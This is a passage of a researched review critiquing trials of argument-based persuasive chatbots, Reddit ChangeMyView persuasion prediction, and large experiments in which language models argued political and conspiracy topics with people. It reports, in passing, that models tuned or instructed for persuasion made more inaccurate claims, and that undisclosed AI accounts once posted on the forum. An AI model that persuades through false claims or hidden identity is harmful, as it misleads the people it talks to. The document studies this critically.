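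Persuasion may not explain all of even the small average gain. The chatbot always argued against the side on which a user had placed the slider. Someone who set it further out than they meant to would tend to set it nearer the middle the second time, and this would count as persuasion. The trial had no group that set the slider twice without hearing any arguments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

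The comparison between complete and incomplete conversations offers less support for formal acceptability than it seems to, because users helped determine which conversations were complete. With the random chatbot, users moved by 0.203 points on average when it won and by only 0.022 when it didn't. But in 41 of the 64 incomplete conversations, the user had disagreed with a statement and found no suitable objection. These users were already reporting that the chatbot hadn't convinced them, so it is not surprising that their sliders moved less. A user who clicked "agree" at the same point would have helped keep the conversation complete. The formal win is therefore partly a result of persuasion and can't be treated as an independent cause of it.

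A fairer comparison would use the 20 conversations in which the random chatbot left an objection unanswered and the user never chose the "disagree" option. Which users ended up in this group depended partly on chance, although people who raised many objections were probably more likely to be in it. Hadoux and colleagues do not report this group's changes in belief separately.

With the tailored chatbot, the gap between complete and incomplete conversations almost disappears, but the average for incomplete conversations comes from only 22 people. Thirteen of them moved away from the chatbot's position, and the average is positive only because three others moved towards it by at least a point.

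### Whether the tailoring helped

Across all users, the tailored chatbot's average gain was 0.023 points larger than the random chatbot's. Nine users of each chatbot moved at least a full point towards its position. Fewer of the tailored chatbot's users stayed exactly where they were, so slightly more moved towards its position, but more also moved away from it.

Hadoux and colleagues base their conclusion on a separate significance test for each group. The change was significant among users of the tailored chatbot (p = 0.018) but not the random one (p = 0.836). This does not show that the chatbots differed, because two groups can change by nearly the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. In complete conversations, the random chatbot had the larger average gain, even though its change was not significant.

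Direct comparisons of the two groups show no significant difference. The researchers compared users' final slider positions and got p-values of 0.99 for all conversations and 0.57 for complete ones. These tests don't measure how far users moved, but the groups' starting positions were also similar. With the tailored chatbot, 65 of 126 users moved the right way, compared with 58 of 119 with the random one (p-value about 0.66).

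The tests within each group also seem to have a more basic fault, because some were for a change in the wrong direction. The slider measured support for abolishing the fees, so success meant a fall for users who heard the case for keeping them and a rise for the 51 who heard the case for abolition. The printed statistics for those 51 fit a one-sided test for a fall. The pooled tests appear to have used the same raw scale, which would count people whom the chatbot had persuaded to support abolition as failures. On that scale, the random chatbot's gains in the two groups almost cancel out, leaving an average of about 0.01 points, which may be why its result was so far from significant. Testing the abolition groups for a rise gives p-values of about 0.15 for the tailored chatbot and 0.06 for the random one.

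Users who heard the case for keeping the fees do not have this problem, and their results are the most favourable to tailoring. They moved by an average of 0.146 points with the tailored chatbot and 0.094 with the random one. Only the change with the tailored chatbot was significant, but the two groups' final positions again did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.77).

Hadoux and colleagues incorrectly write that 55.77% of the people who used the tailored chatbot experienced positive changes. That figure covers only complete conversations; for all users, it is 51.6%. In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, they called the tailored chatbot "superior". In the abstract of the journal version, they say only that they compared the two systems, although in the discussion they still say that the tailored choices outperformed the baseline. They acknowledge that the results are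 modest and need improvement or replication.

Beliefs and concerns may still be useful for choosing arguments. The trial could have missed a small benefit, and it tailored the arguments only slightly. It also combined beliefs with concerns, so even a clear success would not have shown which had helped. The researchers suggest testing each separately. Later trials of language models have tested personalisation on much larger groups.

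### Concerns without beliefs

Some evidence on concerns alone already existed. *Comfort or safety?* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2019) described a chatbot that encouraged people to cycle to work. The chatbot used 51 arguments and eight types of concern, such as safety, comfort and time. If a user objected that cycling in the city is dangerous, it might reply that bright clothing makes cycling much safer.

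Before building the chatbot, the researchers checked whether people's concerns predict which arguments they choose. Forty-nine people compared the concerns in pairs and then picked the most persuasive counterargument to each of six arguments. Their choices mostly agreed with their stated preferences. This is good evidence about which arguments people find persuasive, but not about whether those arguments actually persuade them.

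Of the 49 people, 27 had no concern or group of concerns that clearly ranked first. Some had circular preferences, as when somebody prefers comfort to time, time to health, and health to comfort. A system that assumes each user ranks their concerns would have misrepresented many of these people.

The chatbot predicted users' preferences from their personality and background, as the later fees chatbot did. But for 17 of the 22 pairs of concerns it needed, it predicted the same preference for every user. So it relied mostly on a general ranking of what people care about, and only occasionally on anything about the individual user.

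The trial involved 99 British workers who did not cycle or walk to work, and it measured their belief that they should cycle, on a scale from −5 to 5.

| | Chose arguments by concern (50 users) | Chose arguments at random (49 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief rose | 26% | 22% |
| Belief fell | 12% | 24% |
| Average change | 0.33 | −0.06 |

The groups differed mainly in how many people the chatbot put off. This difference would be useful if it were real, since irrelevant arguments can make users impatient. Hadoux and Hunter report that it was significant, with a p-value below 0.035, but they treated the first group's results as fixed expected values, even though those results also depended on which fifty people happened to take part. An ordinary test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.27.

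### Asking meat eaters what worries them

A chatbot can also ask people directly what concerns them. The one tested in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hunter and colleagues, 2019) asked meat eaters whether they were more concerned about the effect of eating meat on their health or on the environment and animals.

The researchers had first asked 100 other meat eaters which counterarguments appealed to them. Some directly contradicted the person's reason for eating meat. For example, one reply to someone who eats it for the taste was that raw meat doesn't taste good and the flavour comes from preparation and seasoning. Others ignored the reason and described a consequence, such as a lower risk of heart disease from eating less meat. Participants picked about half of the counterarguments about consequences but only 6% of the direct ones, which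 are the most obvious choice formally because they most clearly attack the user's reason in an argument graph.

The chatbot therefore used only arguments about consequences. It presented twelve, and users clicked to agree or disagree with each. Users who disagreed typed their reasons, but the program did not interpret the text and only asked for more if an answer was short. The matched version drew all twelve arguments from the user's chosen concern, while the mixed version drew six from each concern. The researchers also tested both versions with an extra question, "Why do you eat meat then?", after every argument that a user accepted. Many users found this irritating.

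At the start and end, users said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". Each version had 50 users.

| Version | More willing to eat less meat | Less willing | Average change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 12 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Matched, with the extra question | 22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mixed, with the extra question | 8 | 7 | 0.10 |

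These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Users rejected about 3.5 of the twelve arguments without the extra question and four with it, in both the matched and mixed versions. Arguments about users' own concern nevertheless did more to change their intentions, so in this study judged acceptability did not explain why one version persuaded more people than the other. For example, a user can agree that cattle farming destroys forests and still see no reason to change what they eat.

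One limit of the study is that the paper describes recruiting 50 people for each version but does not mention assigning them at random. Users of the matched version also said what worried them and then read twelve arguments about it, so they may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. Finally, the result relies on intentions that people stated to a chatbot, and saying you intend to eat less meat is much easier than doing it.

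### Chatbots that answered typed arguments

Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, returned to university fees with a chatbot that did use what people typed. Its graph came from 1,288 arguments written by members of the public. When a user typed an argument, the program looked for the most similar one in the graph and replied with a counterargument to that one. If it found no match, it used one of seven general arguments for keeping the fees.

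The baseline version picked a counterargument at random. The tailored version first classified the user's argument under one of five concerns, partly by words such as "debt", "tax" or "job", and then looked for a counterargument that addressed the same concern. It guessed what mattered to a user from the point the user had just made, whereas the chatbot in the later trial by Hadoux and colleagues needed a personality test to do this.

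Fifty people talked to each version on Facebook. With the tailored version, 23 moved towards keeping the fees and one moved away, compared with four and five for the baseline. More users of the tailored version said its arguments were relevant (31 against 21), but they were no more likely to feel understood or to think it had addressed all their points.

This is a much larger effect than in the menu-based trial on the same topic. Answering a concern the user has raised may work better than predicting concerns from personality, as the results from the meat chatbot also suggest. But the design allows other explanations. Chalaguine and Hunter trained the tailored version partly on the baseline version's conversations, so the two versions ran one after the other, and their users may have differed in ways unrelated to the chatbots. The chatbots gave about twelve arguments in a typical conversation,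 and seven of these were the general ones, so the whole difference between the versions depends on roughly five replies per conversation. That makes a jump from four persuaded users to 23 surprising. Repeating the trial with random assignment would be more useful than any further analysis of these hundred people.

In 2021 Chalaguine and her colleagues tested a chatbot on people who did not want a Covid-19 vaccine. Participants typed their reasons for refusing, and the chatbot replied with arguments from a small store, according to the programme of the programming conference PyConDE & PyData Berlin (2024). Chalaguine (2024), in *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?*, reports that 20% of participants changed their stance in favour of vaccination. Neither account gives a figure for a comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those changes the chatbot caused.

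A French trial by Sacha Altay and colleagues compared a vaccine chatbot with a control condition. The Communication Initiative reports that chatbot users were more willing to take a Covid-19 vaccine straight afterwards, including among the third of participants who had been least willing at the start. At a later survey, however, the two groups' attitudes and intentions no longer differed significantly. Brand and Stafford (2022) also found the immediate effect among vaccine-hesitant people in Britain.

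None of the fees, cycling and meat trials compared a chatbot with the same arguments on a page. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022) made that comparison for genetically modified food. Some participants saw answers to the most common objections all at once, and others selected the ones they wanted in a chatbot. Both groups became much more positive about the food than people who read a control message, but the study found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list. If that holds for other topics, having good answers may matter more than having a clever way to choose between them.

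## Predicting changed minds on Reddit from argument graphs

Unlike the recruited participants in the chatbot trials, people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, start arguments of their own accord and announce publicly when a reply has changed their view. In 2026, three researchers used this record to test whether a gradual semantics can detect a change of mind from the arguments in a discussion. The semantics did only slightly better than guessing. This seems partly due to the formula they used, so the result is weaker evidence of a gap between acceptability and persuasion than it first appears.

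### The forum and its delta

Someone who starts a discussion on ChangeMyView states an opinion, gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The forum opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). (Researchers later ran undisclosed AI accounts there.)

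A delta has a clear advantage over a rating because it comes from the person the replies are trying to persuade and points to a particular reply. But it is a coarse measure. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) distinguishes full reversals from modified views and from concessions that the other side has a good point, and a delta can mark any of these. A poster who changes their mind a week later may not leave a delta. Deltas are also rare. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,643 among about a million comments from 2013 to 2015, or roughly one in every 87.

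Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected those discussions in *Winning Arguments* and were among the first to look for patterns in them. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Challengers who had written five replies in an exchange with the poster had almost no chance of success.

Tan and colleagues also paired similarly worded replies to the same post, only one of which had won a delta, and trained a program to pick the winner. Using only the overlap in wording between the reply and the post, the program was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a baseline that used only the words of the reply. Winning replies tended to contain more content words that the poster had not used, perhaps because they brought in new considerations. The researchers deliberately did not examine the quality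 of the reasoning.

They had less success in predicting from the opening post whether a poster would change their mind. Their best program had an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen poster who changed their mind than to a randomly chosen poster who didn't. People who tried a version of the task did no better than chance.

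### From a discussion to a number

In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Siddharth Bhargava, Sara Tonelli and Patricia Martín-Rodilla took up the question that Tan and colleagues had set aside. They sampled 500 discussions about health, migration, climate and European integration, half of them with a delta. Their system turns each discussion into an argument graph in four steps:

1. A language model cuts the text into short statements.
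2. For each statement, a program selects later statements that are similar in meaning or follow closely after it.
3. A second language model decides whether each selected statement supports the earlier one, attacks it or does neither. It does this twice, with a third attempt if the answers differ.
4. The same model identifies the poster's central claim, and the researchers check its choice.

This left 384 usable discussions, 202 of them with a delta. The average graph has about 64 statements and 125 links.

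A gradual semantics then computes the strength of the poster's claim. In the simplest version, every statement starts at 1. The system repeats three calculations until the strengths settle:

- net influence = 0.1 × starting strength + supporters' strengths − 3 × attackers' strengths
- target = 1 / (1 + e^(−net influence / 0.2))
- new strength = half the old strength + half the target

Attacks count triple because supports greatly outnumber them in these graphs. The system predicts a delta if the claim's final strength differs from its starting strength by at least 0.3.

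Suppose a graph contains only a poster's claim and one argument attacking it. In the first round, the claim's net influence is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9, which gives a target of almost zero, so its strength falls from 1 to 0.5. It falls to 0.25 in the next round and eventually to nearly zero. The attacker also weakens, although nothing attacks it, because its net influence is only 0.1. It settles at 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62.

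The same calculation for other small graphs shows a problem.

| Links to the poster's claim | Final strength | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 0.97 | no delta |
| One attacker | 0.00 | delta |
| One attacker, itself attacked by an unattacked argument | 0.62 | delta |
| One attacker and three supporters | 0.62 | delta |
| One attacker and four supporters | 0.97 | no delta |

In the third row, the only objection to the claim has been defeated. Dung's theory would reinstate the claim, but the system predicts that the poster has abandoned it. The formula keeps a tenth of the starting strength, so a claim falls by 0.38 when its supporters and attackers have no effect, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3. With these settings, the prediction depends almost entirely on whether the claim's support outweighs three times the attacks on it. The rest of the graph matters only through its effect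 on the claim's direct supporters and attackers.

The printed rule also treats a rise in strength the same as a fall. This makes no difference when every claim starts at 1, because strengths can then only fall, but the researchers also tried other starting values. A claim that starts at 0.3 and has one supporter that starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.95, and the rule counts this rise as a sign that the poster was persuaded to give up the claim.

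### How well it predicted deltas

Besides giving every statement the same starting strength, Bhargava and colleagues tried setting the strengths by an argument-quality score, by a statement's position in the graph, and by both. They also combined the four versions by vote, predicting a delta when at least two versions did. The table shows results for the graph variant that did best overall. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted deltas that were real with the share of real deltas that the system found.

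| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.564 | 0.520 |
| Start based on position | 0.469 | 0.549 |
| Start based on quality score | 0.470 | 0.511 |
| Start based on both | 0.511 | 0.505 |
| Vote of the four versions | 0.514 | 0.568 |
| Regression on four simple features | 0.587 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.6 27B reading the discussion | 0.523 | 0.253 |
| GPT-oss 20B reading the discussion | 0.504 | 0.134 |

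The best AUC is 0.564, with a 95% interval of 0.503 to 0.618, so the system probably does better than chance (0.5), but not by much. The printed accuracy and F1 imply that this version predicted a delta in 156 discussions, was right about 93 of them, and missed 109 other discussions that did have a delta.

The abstract reports an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56 for the "best configuration", but the two scores come from different versions. The vote had the best F1, but its AUC was close to chance. Predicting a delta for every discussion would have scored a higher F1, 0.69. The two language models have low F1 scores mainly because they seldom predicted a delta. They trail the uniform start by much less on AUC than on F1.

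The regression is the most informative comparison. It uses the number of direct attacks on the claim, attacks in the whole graph, and links pointing at the claim, along with the ratio of supports to attacks. These simple counts gave a higher AUC than any version of the semantics, although the researchers conclude that their system moderately outperforms this baseline. The system's best accuracy and best F1 are slightly higher than the regression's (55.2% against 53.9%, and 0.568 against 0.564), but they come from different versions. The researchers give no interval for the regression, so its lead in AUC could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that computing strengths improved on counting links. The counts may partly reflect length, since the sampled discussions with a delta were shorter on average (78 sentences against 108).

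Adding the argument-quality scores did not help, and using them as starting values lowered the AUC to below 0.5. This is weak evidence about normative quality as a whole, because the scoring model had learned from human ratings of relevance, which is only one part of that quality.

### Errors, the formula or a real gap

Errors in building the graphs could hide a real relationship. The researchers checked samples of the output by hand and found it largely stable, but they do not report how often the links matched human judgments. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, give some reason for concern. They asked four language models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength, then compared these rankings with the ones a gradual semantics computed from a graph the models could not see. With the most helpful prompts, the average correlation was 0.46 for debates of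 about 13 arguments, but only 0.33 and 0.28 for two acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* with 39 and 33 arguments, which are still smaller than the Reddit graphs.

However, the Reddit system uses its model only to decide whether one statement attacks another, which is easier than ranking a whole debate. When Misra and colleagues tested language models on such pairs, the models recovered the links between points and counterpoints written for a debate website. An imperfect graph can also be useful. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (Li, Durmus and Cardie, 2020) used an older program to label the sentences in debates as facts, values, personal testimony and so on, and to find which ones supported others. Its labels agreed with at least one of two human annotators only about 64% of the time, but adding this information raised accuracy in predicting debate winners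 from 75.29% to 77.28%. The sequence of sentence types helped more than the links did.

The semantics is more likely to be at fault, because the regression used the same graphs and did at least as well. A formula that treats a defeated objection as successful is also a poor test of whether formal acceptability predicts persuasion. Bhargava and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. In many discussions, supporting statements outweigh the attacks even when attacks count triple, and these statements can include the poster's own reasons for the view. In long chains of argument, an objection far from the central claim loses its influence on that claim.

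Graphs also discard most of the order in which people spoke, which may weaken their predictions. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) reports that programs that read a debate turn by turn predicted the winner better than programs that used only a graph. Adding links between arguments and counterarguments to the sequence still helped, so argument structure may work better combined with the order of turns than on its own.

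The remaining possibility is that well-defended claims and unchanged minds are only weakly related. The university-fees trial already suggested this, since many users moved away from the position of a chatbot that had won under Dung's theory. Reddit posters can also award a delta for one good exception while the main claim stands, or stop replying after losing the argument. But the Reddit result is weak evidence for this explanation until researchers rule out the others. They could draw the graphs for a sample of discussions by hand and run several semantics on them. If accurate graphs and a formula that respects defence still predicted deltas poorly, the evidence would be much stronger.

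### Who is listening and how the reply is written

An argument graph also yields only one verdict per discussion, whatever formula is used, although listeners differ. In *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation*, Durmus (2021) studied Debate.org, where two users debated in rounds and other users voted on them. A program that uses only the debaters' language must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate. Because voters responded differently to the same debate, such a program could reach at most 74.53% accuracy in one of her tasks, however well it analyzed the arguments.

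Durmus found that users' prior beliefs, recorded in their profiles as positions on issues such as abortion, were essential for predicting who would persuade them. When she predicted debaters' success over time, the most useful social information was about the network of people who voted on their debates, and combining it with language gave the best results. Successful debaters may attract more voters, so these findings do not show that a network makes anyone more persuasive. Votes for the more convincing side measure perceived persuasiveness, and a voter may have agreed with that side all along.

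Freeborn and colleagues studied how people argue on ChangeMyView. They first asked two versions of the language model Llama to read half a discussion and estimate the chance of a delta. Even after rescaling, the estimates were slightly worse than a forecast based on how common deltas are. The researchers then had a model label each reply for ten strategies. Conceding a point had the strongest positive association with deltas, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the poster's assumptions, changing the subject, and using logic and evidence all had negative associations, though the association was weaker for logic and evidence.

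Tan and colleagues found that replies with links to sources were more likely to win, which fits the experimental finding that messages with more evidence persuade better. We can't conclude from the label that evidence puts people off, because it records whether a reply mentions evidence, not whether the evidence is good, and logical reasoning was the most common strategy on the forum. The association with concession may also run partly the other way, if challengers make concessions to posters who are already being reasonable.

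These findings can depend heavily on measurement, as research on storytelling shows. Two earlier analyses had found little connection between storytelling and deltas. Nabhani and colleagues trained a model to rate how story-like a comment is, rather than just classify it as a story or not, and applied it to 963,253 comments. Comments rated one standard deviation higher had 1.57 times the odds of a delta, after adjusting for comment length and differences between users. For an average comment, that would raise the chance of a delta from about 1.1% to 1.8%.

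Among story features, the best predictor was curiosity, meaning the text leaves the reader wanting to know more about what happened. Surprise had a small negative association when the researchers used its rating, but a clear positive one when they recorded only whether it was present. The analysis did not control for topic, and people may both tell more stories and change their minds more readily when discussing dating advice than tax policy.

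### Language models as judges of what persuades people

Developers could ask a language model which replies will change minds instead of choosing features themselves. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, gave three models the pairs of replies that Tan and colleagues had assembled. Between 57% and 65% of the time, the models correctly picked the reply that had changed someone's mind. The best model only matched the wording-overlap program from 2016.

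Accuracy rose to between 73% and 82% when the models instead rated each reply on qualities such as how interesting or shareable it was, and a separate program made the prediction from those ratings. Apparent truthfulness was among the least useful ratings, possibly because it varied little between replies. The jump in accuracy needs checking, because the researchers describe giving the models each pair of replies with "one labeled positive, one negative". If the models could see those labels, they may have rated the winning replies higher because of them. Nobody compared the ratings with human ones either.

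In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs, showing them one reply at a time. Each model played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. Agreement with the real posters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had won deltas, even GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters, so asking several of them would not necessarily correct their errors.

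Models and people both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But people were more likely to award a delta to a reply whose vocabulary differed from the post's, as Tan and colleagues had found, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. A developer who used these models to select arguments would therefore tend to discard some of the new considerations that change people's minds. The models also seemed less responsive to purely emotional appeals, although these made up only about 1% of replies.

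When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight judged fewer replies persuasive. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of all judgments that wrongly accepted a losing reply fell from 37.6% to 8.6%, while the share that wrongly rejected a winning one rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but the two wordings of the task would have led a developer to opposite conclusions about how easily people change their minds.

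The study did not ask other people to guess which replies had won deltas, so the models' low agreement with deltas does not show that they are worse at this than people. We also can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of predicting a stranger's reaction to a single reply. Some of the losing replies may have been persuasive too, since a poster might not have read them or might have awarded the delta later in the same exchange.

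## Large trials of language models that argue with people

The chatbots that argued about fees, cycling and meat could only use arguments that people had already written. A large language model writes its own arguments on almost any subject and responds to whatever the user types, so researchers can test persuasion on hundreds of issues without drawing an argument graph for each. Since 2024, trials with up to tens of thousands of participants have found that a few minutes of conversation changes people's stated views, often by around ten points on a hundred-point scale. The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying facts. But the most persuasive models also tend to make more false claims, and several models moved people about as far towards a false conclusion as away from one.

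### Ninety-one thousand political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest of these trials, in three studies with a total of 76,977 participants (42,357 individuals, as some took part more than once). All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

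The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive model, moving people 11.8 points towards its position relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points, xAI's Grok-3 9.1, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o 8.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still kept between 36% and 42% of the original change.

Some participants read a single 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved other participants 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The earlier trial on genetically modified food found no evidence that a chatbot persuaded people better than a list of answers. The two results may be compatible, because a nine-minute conversation can include many more arguments than a 200-word message, whereas the list already covered the most common objections.

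The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
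| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Of these methods, choosing replies by their predicted effect is the closest to what SPA did. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a user's opinion would move. During a new conversation, the arguing model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. They report in their preprint that this method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from it.

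A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than the training that developers gave it after it had learned from large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), an earlier experiment with 24 models, found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness.

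### What personal information adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments. The simplest gave the model the user's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two also used nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI, to train either the arguing model or the model that chose its replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than a point. The sample was large enough to show that the benefit is real but small, which the fees trial could not do with its 245 users.

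The 0.43 points are the added benefit of knowing about users before the conversation. Even without personal information, the model could read what users typed and respond to it, so this result doesn't mean that what an argument addresses is unimportant. A chatbot that asks meat eaters whether they worry more about health or the environment gets much of the useful information from their answers.

Other researchers have put more emphasis on the power of tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues' examples include a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and his colleagues and *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In the second study, participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate more to politicians who used such messages, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard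 deviation in how liberal they were. Most of this evidence is about how persuasive people found the messages, not whether the messages persuaded them.

Two experiments that measured beliefs detected no added benefit from tailoring arguments to the person. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations clearly beat a single generic message. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued with Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. One version tailored its information to the person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. The two experiments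 together had 1,802 participants, so they could have missed a benefit as small as half a point.

### More claims, fewer of them true

For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model. The plainest instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing connects a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

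The researchers then counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could in principle verify, a number they call *information density*. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77, though the uncertainty range is 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Across all the conditions in the trial, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

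The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims. A model trying to supply high-quality evidence may also choose more relevant arguments or sound more authoritative, so adding ten claims will not necessarily gain three points. The general pattern still fits the older message studies, in which giving more evidence was one of the more dependable ways to improve a message.

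If persuasion depends on producing information quickly, a language model should have an advantage over any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI with random crowd workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive. However, the exchanges were written, which suits a fast writer, and champion debaters train to speak.

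The added information was often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model with web access to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but that share fell when the most persuasive models concentrated on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
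|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared in training. Choosing replies by their predicted effect made the open models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training them on earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly affected persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but 12.5 points less accurate. The models were not instructed or trained to say false things. The danger in tuning a system for agreement is that accuracy can fall anyway, though the loss from choosing replies was small.

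Combining the most effective model, instruction and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

Falsehoods could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A better reason is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not significantly more persuasive. False claims therefore seem no more persuasive than true ones, though the data don't show whether they are less so.

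### Facts about conspiracies and candidates

Many psychologists have argued that people believe conspiracy theories because the beliefs satisfy a need, so these theories are a hard test of whether facts can change minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued against a theory that the participant believed, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its starting level and was still lower two months later. Someone who started at 80 on the hundred-point scale would typically fall to 64 and still lean towards the theory.

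In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows from an error in merging code. The finding still looks sound. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which have 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and again show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

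The follow-up experiments tested which part of the conversation makes it persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo had been very polite and built rapport with people, so the researchers told the model to drop this and just present facts. David Rand told Nieman Lab that this version worked just as well. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. It also persisted when people thought the AI was human, according to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

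Facts may change people's beliefs more when presented in an argument than when read on a page. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment from the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought it was staged and some Republicans suspected an inside job. People who discussed their theory with a model ended up 0.38 standard deviations less convinced than control participants, who had either chatted about something else or read a fact sheet about the attack.

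Experiments on elections found similar but smaller effects. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, talking to a pro-Harris AI for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). According to one researcher's summary of Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' paper, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

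Lin and colleagues also instructed the model to make no factual claims. According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, this made it substantially less persuasive. This is stronger evidence that factual claims persuade people than a correlation with the number of claims, although a model without facts may also be less persuasive because it argues awkwardly.

### Good evidence or the look of it

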